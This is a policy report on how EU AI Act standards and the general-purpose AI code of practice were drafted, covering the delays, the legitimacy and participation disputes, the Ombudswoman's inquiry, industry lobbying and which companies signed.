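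Within days, the leaders of several of the standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members also warned of serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was particularly hard to reach. CMS describes the shortened procedure as relying on existing rules, so there was disagreement even about whether the rules allowed it.

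CEN and CENELEC defended the package as exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They had consulted the groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and every draft would still go to the working groups and a public enquiry. People would still be heard, but this did not answer the project leaders' objection that a working group would no longer decide when its own draft was ready.

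ETUC reported that the chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. At a meeting in Copenhagen that November, the committee also received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission promised to assess each standard before its public enquiry, which should reduce the risk of a late rejection.

By December 2025, according to ETUC, the main drafts had reached very different stages:

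| Draft | Working group | Progress in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 2 | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | 2 | Group completing its review of more than 400 reconsideration requests |
| Conformity assessment | 2 | Editorial team restarted, with a draft expected that month |
| Datasets | 3 | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Bias | 3 | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
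| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 4 | Internal ballot starting, with the enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 4 | Internal ballot starting, with the enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | Team rewriting the draft after the Commission's review |

More than two and a half years after the first request, the groups on datasets and bias had not yet produced the working drafts they expected that winter. The two Group 4 drafts were moving much faster than before, so the pressure may have helped. But the fast track had not produced the full set by 21 October 2026, with about ten weeks of the target period left. On that date, the European Parliament's briefing listed only one standard as finished and the rest as in development.

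Group 2 had agreed on the text of the one finished standard by the usual method on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards adopted the package. That text therefore can't be credited to the small drafting group either.

### The EU postpones the law

The high-risk rules could have applied without the standards, which a Commission spokesman stressed in April 2025 "are not mandatory". But compliance would have cost companies more. Smith gives the example of similar standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment, which were late. Until the EU harmonised them in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments because they could not assess their own products without the standards.

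Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the EU in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* to extend the deadlines for the high-risk requirements by 24 months. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply only once the standards and other support for companies were available.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, accepted a delay but chose fixed dates. Under their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation gives late standards as one reason for the postponement, and national governments' delays in setting up supervision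 and conformity assessment as another.

Because the dates are fixed, a company that delays a standard mostly makes its own compliance harder. If the law had applied only once the standards were ready, any company that wanted to put off its legal duties would have had a reason to prolong the drafting. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Still, the EU has already moved the dates once, and the committee's members know it could do so again.

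### The first standard covers management

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Although Group 2 had agreed on the draft unanimously, the standard took exactly a year from that agreement to gain legal effect. The public enquiry and the remaining steps up to adoption took nine months, and the citation came three months later.

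EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work on AI systems, including who is responsible, how it controls a system through its life and what it documents. This is only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, so CEN-CENELEC overstated the standard's effect when it announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything." The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that a company following the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires a quality management system. A company with a recruitment tool, for example, must still show by other means that the tool is accurate and that it trained the tool on suitable data.

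This result fits Roberts and Ziosi's view that traditional standards organisations are better at management processes than at specifications for new technology. The drafts on accuracy, robustness and bias, which deal more directly with how a system performs, were still unfinished. The evidence is limited to one completed standard, though, and risk management proved much harder to agree on even though it is also a process. A committee may find it easier to require a process than a test result, but it still has to agree on what the process should prevent.

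The committee's openness also remained in dispute. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Would a frontier AI standard take as long?

JTC 21 has not tried to write a standard for frontier models. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. The Commission pointed developers to a code of practice that independent experts had drafted. The committee's record therefore cannot show how long a consensus body would need to agree on, say, a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

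A committee writing standards for frontier AI could have an easier task in some ways. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, schools, hospitals and police forces, and the possible harms differ among them. Far fewer companies develop frontier models, and a committee could start with one or two severe dangers. It would not have to write standards on ten connected subjects at once, unless a legislature asked it to.

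The lack of prior art would probably be a bigger problem for a committee on frontier AI. JTC 21 could at least draw on long experience with quality management and product safety, whereas evaluators are still working out how to test a model that acts alone for days. The Commission believed that JTC 21 had a serious shortage of expertise. If that was right, a frontier AI committee could have a worse one, unless the AI companies that have largely stayed away from traditional standards organisations sent their engineers.

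The steps after agreement are easier to compare because they depend less on the subject. A frontier standard that took the same route as EN 18286 could also wait a year between unanimous agreement and legal effect. If Anthropic's estimate of a four-month doubling time held, the length of task that leading models can complete would grow eightfold in that year, and 16-fold during a 16-month postponement like the one for recruitment and credit scoring systems.

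## Who takes part in standard-setting, and what makes the result legitimate?

Although hundreds of people took part in JTC 21, a campaign group complained that a few large companies dominated it and that outsiders could not see who was drafting the rules. The complaint was about legitimacy, meaning whether the people a standard affects have good reason to accept it.

### Input, throughput and output

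Political scientists often judge legitimacy by three tests: who is represented when a body makes a rule (input), whether the procedure is open, fair and accountable (throughput), and whether the rule works (output). Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output in his work on the EU, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose engineers from five software companies meet in private and write a good test for discrimination in recruitment tools within six months. The output may be excellent, but job applicants had no say, and outsiders don't know why the engineers chose that test. A committee that included trade unions and equality bodies and published its minutes would have better input and throughput. But if it took four years, employers would meanwhile use untested tools on the applicants the unions were meant to protect.

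CEN and CENELEC faced this conflict in October 2025, when they weakened the working groups' control over six late drafts to finish them sooner. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later warned about EU policymaking generally that "speed cannot come at the expense of legitimacy", according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). Her warning makes most sense for input and throughput legitimacy. Delay can also weaken output legitimacy, because a standard may arrive too late to protect anyone.

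### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, identified 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Civil society made up 9 per cent. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

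Outsiders have trouble checking such a count because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers. The European Commission told the Ombudswoman that even the two bodies' internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The 143 members may also be only part of the committee, since more than 300 experts took part in its meeting in Norway a few months later.

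By contrast, the Commission says a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025 shows that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts.

Both results could be right if consultants were classified differently in each. If all 24 consultants in the campaign group's count had called themselves independent, 89 of the 143 members, or 62 per cent, would fall outside the corporate category. A consultant might advise a ministry or an AI company, so neither label is a reliable guide to whose interests that person represents. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't easily see how many experts replied or how they described themselves.

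The number of experts a group sends is a poor measure of its power, because national standards bodies cast the votes. A multinational company can try to influence several votes by sending employees to several countries' mirror committees. A campaigner who attends every drafting meeting may also change more of the text than several company experts who rarely speak.

The Commission thinks a large role for industry is reasonable because drafting requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of harmonised standards. This is a fair argument about output, but it applies better to some companies than to others. Several leading AI developers largely avoid traditional committees, so a committee can have many corporate members and still lack people who build frontier models.

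### Who can afford to attend?

JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 lasted four days, and ETUC reported that about 200 people registered. A charity with five employees that sends one to a plenary loses a fifth of its staff for most of a week and also has to pay for the trip. Most of the drafting takes place in working groups that hold their own meetings, and a large technology company can assign a different specialist to each group.

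The EU pays several organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in standard-setting. According to the European Commission, even these organisations struggle to do so because the work is long and expensive. The Commission also mentions a lack of standardisation skills. AFNOR, the French standards body, is using EU money to develop training for JTC 21's members.

Participation also varies by country. The Copenhagen meeting drew people from 22 European countries and observers from Japan and Canada. CEN has national members in more than 30 countries, so several of those countries sent nobody. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI has a wider membership, but well over half of the world's countries neither participate nor observe. Membership figures probably overstate the involvement of poorer countries, because a national body can join a committee without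 the money or specialists to send anyone.

Poorer countries that belong to ISO or IEC can still vote in the enquiry ballot, but they need someone to read the draft and explain what should change. By that stage, other countries have settled most of the text.

Countries outside Europe have even less influence over European standards. A company in Kenya that wants to sell a recruitment tool in the EU must meet the AI Act's requirements, but Kenya has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. Kenya can vote only when those bodies leave a standard to ISO and IEC, as they did with one on logging by AI systems.

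### What rights do unions, consumers and small firms have?

Regulation (EU) 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standardisation, requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. It also allows the EU to fund European organisations that represent these groups, known as Annex III organisations after the annex that sets out the criteria they must meet.

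All four follow JTC 21's work. The grant figures below are annual averages that the Commission reported to the Ombudswoman, and the grants cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
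| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and joins several working groups |

The regulation lets these organisations send experts to meetings, take part in technical discussions and comment on drafts, and their participation is well funded. The Commission also consults them before it requests a standard. But they cannot vote on the finished draft, so they have no power to block it.

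They can also gain influence less formally. SBS leads the group that drafted the first finished AI Act standard and is still working on risk management. A working group's leader has no extra vote but runs the meetings and can affect which disputes get the most time. SBS represents firms that may have to follow the standards, so "societal stakeholder" and "business" are overlapping categories.

Other non-profit groups use national delegations. Representatives of SaferAI, which works on risks from advanced AI, were in Copenhagen as members of their countries' delegations. This route takes more work, because a group must first persuade its national body, but that body has a vote. Anyone in a member country can also comment during the public enquiry without joining the national standards body. ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the European deadline.

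SBS and ETUC started the inclusiveness group in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs its monthly meetings, and an ANEC representative recently became co-chair. Outsiders have learned much of what they know about the committee's progress from the group's newsletter, which reports on drafts and explains how to comment on them. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudswoman.

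The group has also used its survey to examine gender balance, how much time members can give, and how well they know the AI Act and fundamental rights. It then proposed ways to make the committee more inclusive. It can only make proposals, so its effect depends on whether the committee and the national bodies adopt them.

The European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that it would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that national bodies would have to reduce the cost of taking part for small firms. The Commission also wants to cut the average time it takes to develop a European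 standard from six years to four.

In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small firms' organisations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation. Under the proposal, the Commission could also turn to other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised work. Unions and consumer groups would gain little from stronger rights in CEN if the Commission sent the most important requests to a body where those rights did not apply. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

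### Are harmonised standards part of the law?

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the argument for opening up the committees. In the first case, James Elliott Construction sued a supplier over crushed stone that swelled beneath the floors of a Dublin building and damaged them. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

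In October 2016 the EU's Court of Justice decided that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. The judges relied on the Commission's control over the process, since it requests the standard, monitors the work closely and checks the final draft. The ruling left the standard voluntary but made it harder for the Commission to treat standards as a purely private matter.

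The second ruling was about who can read the standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety and the release of nickel from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations that sell these documents. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should have free access to the law.

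Together, the rulings mean that people can ask the Commission for EN 18286, the quality management standard for AI, now that the Official Journal has cited it. According to Arthur Cox, the citation was made by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The October 2026 proposal would go further and make standards under EU law freely available in online repositories.

Free access to standards improves throughput legitimacy, but the organisations that sell them would lose income. They would need more money from governments, members or participants, and higher participation fees would keep out some of the small groups the EU is trying to bring in.

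Neither ruling settled whether the public can see how a committee reached its decision. The European Commission argues that the ruling on access does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a draft has no legal effect before citation. This is a reasonable reading of the court's decision, but it means that people can read a standard once it has become hard to change, with no established right to see the arguments while they could still influence it.

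### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory raised this problem with the Ombudswoman on 16 July 2025, according to the case summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The organisation had already asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

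In its complaint, the group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and require consultants to name their clients. It also called for public minutes and working documents and a better balance of interests. It pointed to the Commission's own expert groups, which already follow rules on membership, conflicts of interest and transparency.

Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry on 26 September, sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents. In a letter to the campaign group that January, the Commission had said it was "not responsible" for the content of the standards or for how the standards organisations produced them. Anjinho asked how this fitted with the James Elliott ruling, which had described detailed monitoring by the Commission.

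In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it could not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfied the law. It described CEN and CENELEC as private organisations that decide their own internal rules.

Under those rules, working documents should stay within the organisations. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes should not identify each other or each other's employers without consent. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

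European Ombudsman Anjinho responded to this reply in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, what its officials did in JTC 21 and how it had tried to make the process inclusive. She was not satisfied on transparency, because important issues remained about the committee's minutes, agendas and membership. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest required their disclosure. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

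On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho announced that she had asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the AI standards are more transparent. She asked the Commission because her office investigates EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN.

The Ombudswoman cannot force the Commission to act, but EU institutions usually cooperate. Brussels Signal reported in April 2026 that they had followed her office's proposals in 89 per cent of cases and its suggestions in 78 per cent. Compliance may be less likely here, because the Commission would have to change the practice of private organisations as well as its own. Its strongest means of changing their practice is probably the formal request for standards. The request for the AI Act already requires a report every six months on who has participated, and a future one could ask for a public list of affiliations.

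### Should engineers decide what is fair?

Better access to the minutes would show how a committee made its choices, but some critics doubt that a standards committee should make all those choices. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that EU policymakers were relying on standards to explain how companies should protect fundamental rights. In her view, standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights.

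Measurement alone cannot settle what a standard should require. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 100 jobs, and the employer's records list 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B as qualified. A recruitment tool that follows the records perfectly selects 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. If a standard requires equal selection rates, the tool must select 50 people from each group, which means rejecting ten people from group A who are recorded as qualified and selecting ten from group B who are not.

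There are serious arguments for both rules. The first treats people with the same recorded qualifications alike, but the second may be fairer if the records reflect past discrimination. An engineer can calculate each rule's effects and check how reliable the records are, but choosing between the rules is also a moral and legal decision about who should get the jobs.

Acceptable risk raises a similar problem. A stricter chatbot filter might stop more requests for help with a nerve agent but also refuse more legitimate questions from chemists. Most people would agree on the danger, but a committee would still have to decide how many refusals of legitimate questions are acceptable for each dangerous answer prevented.

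Defenders of the European system reply that elected politicians have already made the main choices. The European Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act, and the European Commission checks each standard against it. If a published standard falls short of the law, the Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect.

These safeguards work best when the law contains a clear answer. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should not interpret legal requirements and should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is difficult to meet both conditions for the recruitment tool. If the committee chooses one fairness rule, it has interpreted the law, but if it chooses none, each company can pick the rule that suits its product. ETUC describes the draft on bias as covering, among other things, bias that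 a system's provider or user does not want "according to their specification", which suggests companies would make at least some of these choices themselves.

Another reply is that committees can include people who understand rights. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, both take part in JTC 21. They can point out harms that engineers have missed, which may make the standard work better. They do less to justify a disputed moral choice, because they are also unelected and have no vote.

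A more convincing answer is to divide the decision. The committee would define the possible measures, explain the consequences of each and specify how to test them. A legislature or an accountable regulator would then choose the measure and the acceptable level, as it might with a limit on a pollutant. This keeps the technical work with specialists and lets the public hold someone responsible for the moral choice. It also adds a step, and politicians may avoid the question if any answer will anger somebody. The choice would then probably fall to the committee or the companies by default.

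### How should a body allocate seats and votes?

A body can limit how many seats any one interest holds. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, uses a benchmark of no more than one-third of the seats for any one interest in groups that write safety standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 38 per cent of JTC 21's members as coming from companies, or 55 per cent if consultancies are included. The committee was slightly or far above the benchmark, depending on whom the consultants worked for. Enforcing a cap would require affiliation information that CEN and CENELEC do not publish. JTC 21 has no cap, so its record cannot show whether one would lead to better standards.

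There is better evidence for paying people to participate. An evaluation published by the European Commission in June 2025 found that EU funding for the four Annex III organisations and their technical participation both grew between 2015 and 2023. The grants covered most of their costs. New laws also gave these organisations more standards to follow, so the money may not have caused all of the increase in participation. ECOS, an environmental organisation, receives more than twice as much as ETUC but does less on AI. A funder that wants an organisation to help develop a particular standard may need to pay for that work specifically.

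A body could also publish every vote and comment, with the drafters' responses. Consumers could then see whether their national body had opposed a stricter test, and a company could not quietly ask for a weaker one. The Internet Engineering Task Force keeps its mailing lists and meeting records open to everyone and still produced the internet's main protocols, so openness need not prevent good technical work. However, it gives its standards away, so it has no sales to protect. Some companies might share less about dangerous flaws in their models if competitors and attackers could read every comment. A body could publish the votes and most comments while withholding details that would help an attacker.

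Conflict-of-interest rules can either exclude people or make them disclose their interests. Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission argues that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and expertise the committee needs. This is a strong objection to exclusion, but disclosure would avoid most of the problem because it would only require an engineer to name an employer and a consultant to name relevant clients. The European record contains no direct test of either rule in an AI standards committee, though disclosure would at least resolve the dispute over how many members work for industry.

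Appeals let participants challenge a decision without giving each of them a veto. ISO and IEC allow objectors to appeal, and the EU's formal objection procedure adds a check after publication. A trade union cannot start that procedure itself and would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so. Only one AI Act standard has been cited, and only since October 2026, so there is hardly any experience of how well the procedure works for AI. Appeals are also hard to argue without access to the minutes.

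Citizens' panels could help with the value questions. The EU recently brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss democratic resilience, including AI. They met three times over three months and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. This is evidence that a large and varied panel can finish its work much faster than a standards committee. But the participants discussed broad policy, and the Commission promised only that their proposals would inform its work, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel can improve a standard. A panel on AI standards would need a narrower question, such as which of the two rules for the recruitment tool is fairer, and if the drafters rejected its answer, they would have to explain why in public.

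## Can independent experts write rules faster and still consult widely?

For its rules on the most advanced AI models, the EU appointed 13 independent experts instead of using a consensus committee like JTC 21. The experts consulted about a thousand participants, none of whom could block the text, and finished a code of practice in a little over nine months. But the code is voluntary, so the AI companies could refuse to sign it, which gave them an influence over the experts that a charity or a trade union did not have.

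### What legal force does the code have?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of general-purpose models to document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come specifically from what such models can do. As with high-risk systems, the Act leaves most of the detail to other documents.

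The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council each added some, but neither asked for codes of practice. That idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose a code because formal standard-setting did not suit the short time before the duties took effect.

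A code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. A company that follows the code can use it as evidence of compliance, but the European Commission may decide that the evidence is not enough. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying and can expect more requests for information. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty.

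*Article 56* of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, when the duties took effect, the Commission could write common rules itself. The Act originally also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have left companies with no other way to comply. The version in force since July 2026 no longer includes that power.

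The July 2026 amendment also lets the Commission decide whether to approve a code, though it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Previously the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, had to assess a code together with the Board.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had put themselves forward. Its criteria were expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of countries and genders, according to the European Commission's first draft of the code. The same office would also help to judge the experts' work.

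The experts led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should manage it internally. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs and vice-chairs also held separate workshops for model providers in each drafting round.

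| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites participants and opens a public consultation |
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes with 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first plenary, held online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
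| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with 18 commitments |
| 30 March 2025 | Last day for written comments on the third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the experts missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final code in three chapters |

The experts published the code about 40 weeks (283 days) after their first plenary and 345 days after the invitation. This was 69 days late, but still 23 days before the duties took effect. By comparison, ISO allows 68 weeks just for the steps after a committee agrees.

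Consulting this quickly left the experts little time to consider the submissions. If the 427 submissions averaged ten pages, dividing them among the 13 experts would still have left each with about 330 pages to read. The first draft appeared eight weeks after the consultation closed, and the second followed 35 days later. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged that, with so little time to work on the feedback, they had mainly clarified the text, added essential details and refined their approach.

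The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requested more time for consultation, which was granted. The final version took another 121 days, more than two-fifths of the whole drafting period. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) attributes the delay partly to growing criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration. A week before the code was published, 46 chief executives signed a letter as part of a campaign to "stop the clock" on the rules.

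### Why discrimination came off the mandatory list

The experts had to decide which systemic risks every provider of an advanced model must assess. Their second draft listed mandatory risks, including nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination, and a separate set of additional risks to consider.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft used identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional list of risks. The change appeared in the third draft, so a provider then had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

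Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation that took part in the process, objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable. For example, if employers started using a company's model to rank job applicants, the company could skip the assessment by arguing that it had not foreseen this use, or that much simpler software can discriminate just as badly.

The companies got what they asked for, but this does not prove that the experts gave in to them. Both conditions closely follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the AI Office had highlighted in a note in the second draft. The experts may have concluded that the Act did not let them require more. However, the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so they could have defended keeping discrimination on the list. Without a published explanation of why they accepted one legal argument and rejected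 the other, the public cannot tell how much the lobbying affected their choice.

The copyright rules also became weaker. An earlier draft would have required companies to investigate the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft only required them to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. Corporate Europe Observatory found many similar changes between the second and third drafts, in which obligations became encouragements.

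### Did AI companies get privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. About 350 of them could not attend the provider workshops, where 15 US companies made up nearly half the invitees. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but sources told the Observatory that other participants never received them.

At the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten. People could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they responded to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

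Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. At that point, according to van der Geest, the organisers told them to expect only minor changes. Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, left the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them.

Speed added to the inequality because many charities had only one or two people to follow all four working groups. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some people who praised the process as inclusive thought its pace and the technical knowledge it required kept others out.

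In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final weeks of drafting, while those companies were pressing for a weaker text.

The AI companies saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warned of overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous rules. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

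The Commission justified the workshops by saying that model providers were the main companies the code addressed. It also said that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions". When the code came out, Dawn reported that EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the text. The chairs and vice-chairs had written in March 2025, before the campaigners published their investigation, that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

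There is a good case for the workshops, because the experts needed to know how companies test their models, and an engineer may not describe a security weakness in front of a thousand people. It is harder to defend withholding the minutes or waiting until the third draft to meet civil society groups separately. The AI Office could have published minutes without the confidential details and held that meeting in October 2024 without delaying the drafting much.

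The campaigners relied partly on anonymous sources and published without a reply from the Commission. But named participants described the limits on the large meetings, and the Commission itself confirms that providers had separate workshops. The evidence for unequal access is therefore stronger than the evidence that access caused any particular change.

The experts' independence also depended on the people who helped them. The AI Office hired three organisations, Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture owned Intellera, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the Centre for European Policy Studies.

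Such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, as a professor of public management told the campaigners, and no one has shown that a contractor distorted a summary. But when 13 experts receive hundreds of submissions, whoever summarises them can influence which arguments the experts notice. Rules on conflicts of interest should therefore cover summarising as well as drafting.

### Which companies signed?

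By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with European developers such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Article 56 expressly allows partial adherence only for providers whose models pose no systemic risk, which may leave out the safety duties. The Commission has nevertheless accepted xAI's choice. Dividing the code into three chapters made it easier for a company to accept the parts it liked.

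Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show the Commission by other means that it complies. DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either.

Most leading US developers therefore accepted the code, a better result than traditional standards organisations have had with them. But a company may sign because the code requires little more than the company already does. Before the final draft, a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the experts had to offer terms the companies would accept. If one more strict requirement had driven away OpenAI and Google, the code would have covered far less of the industry. The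 signatures don't show how close the experts came to losing them.

### How does the code change after publication?

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, especially as new standards emerge. It does not set a timetable or provide for a permanent group of drafters. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text. At Anthropic's estimated doubling time of four months, the time horizon of leading models would have grown about 11-fold in those 14 months.

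The AI Office has instead explained how to apply the existing text. The companies that signed the code set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs, to help them apply it consistently. At its third meeting, the taskforce discussed how to forecast dangerous capabilities and identify harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

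The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with a more contentious matter, the "marginal risk" clauses in some companies' safety policies. These clauses could let a company release a riskier model because competitors have already released comparably unsafe ones. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories they could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The office also said that information about how people use a model can be used in assessing systemic risk. It published its account of the meeting on 3 August, 17 days later.

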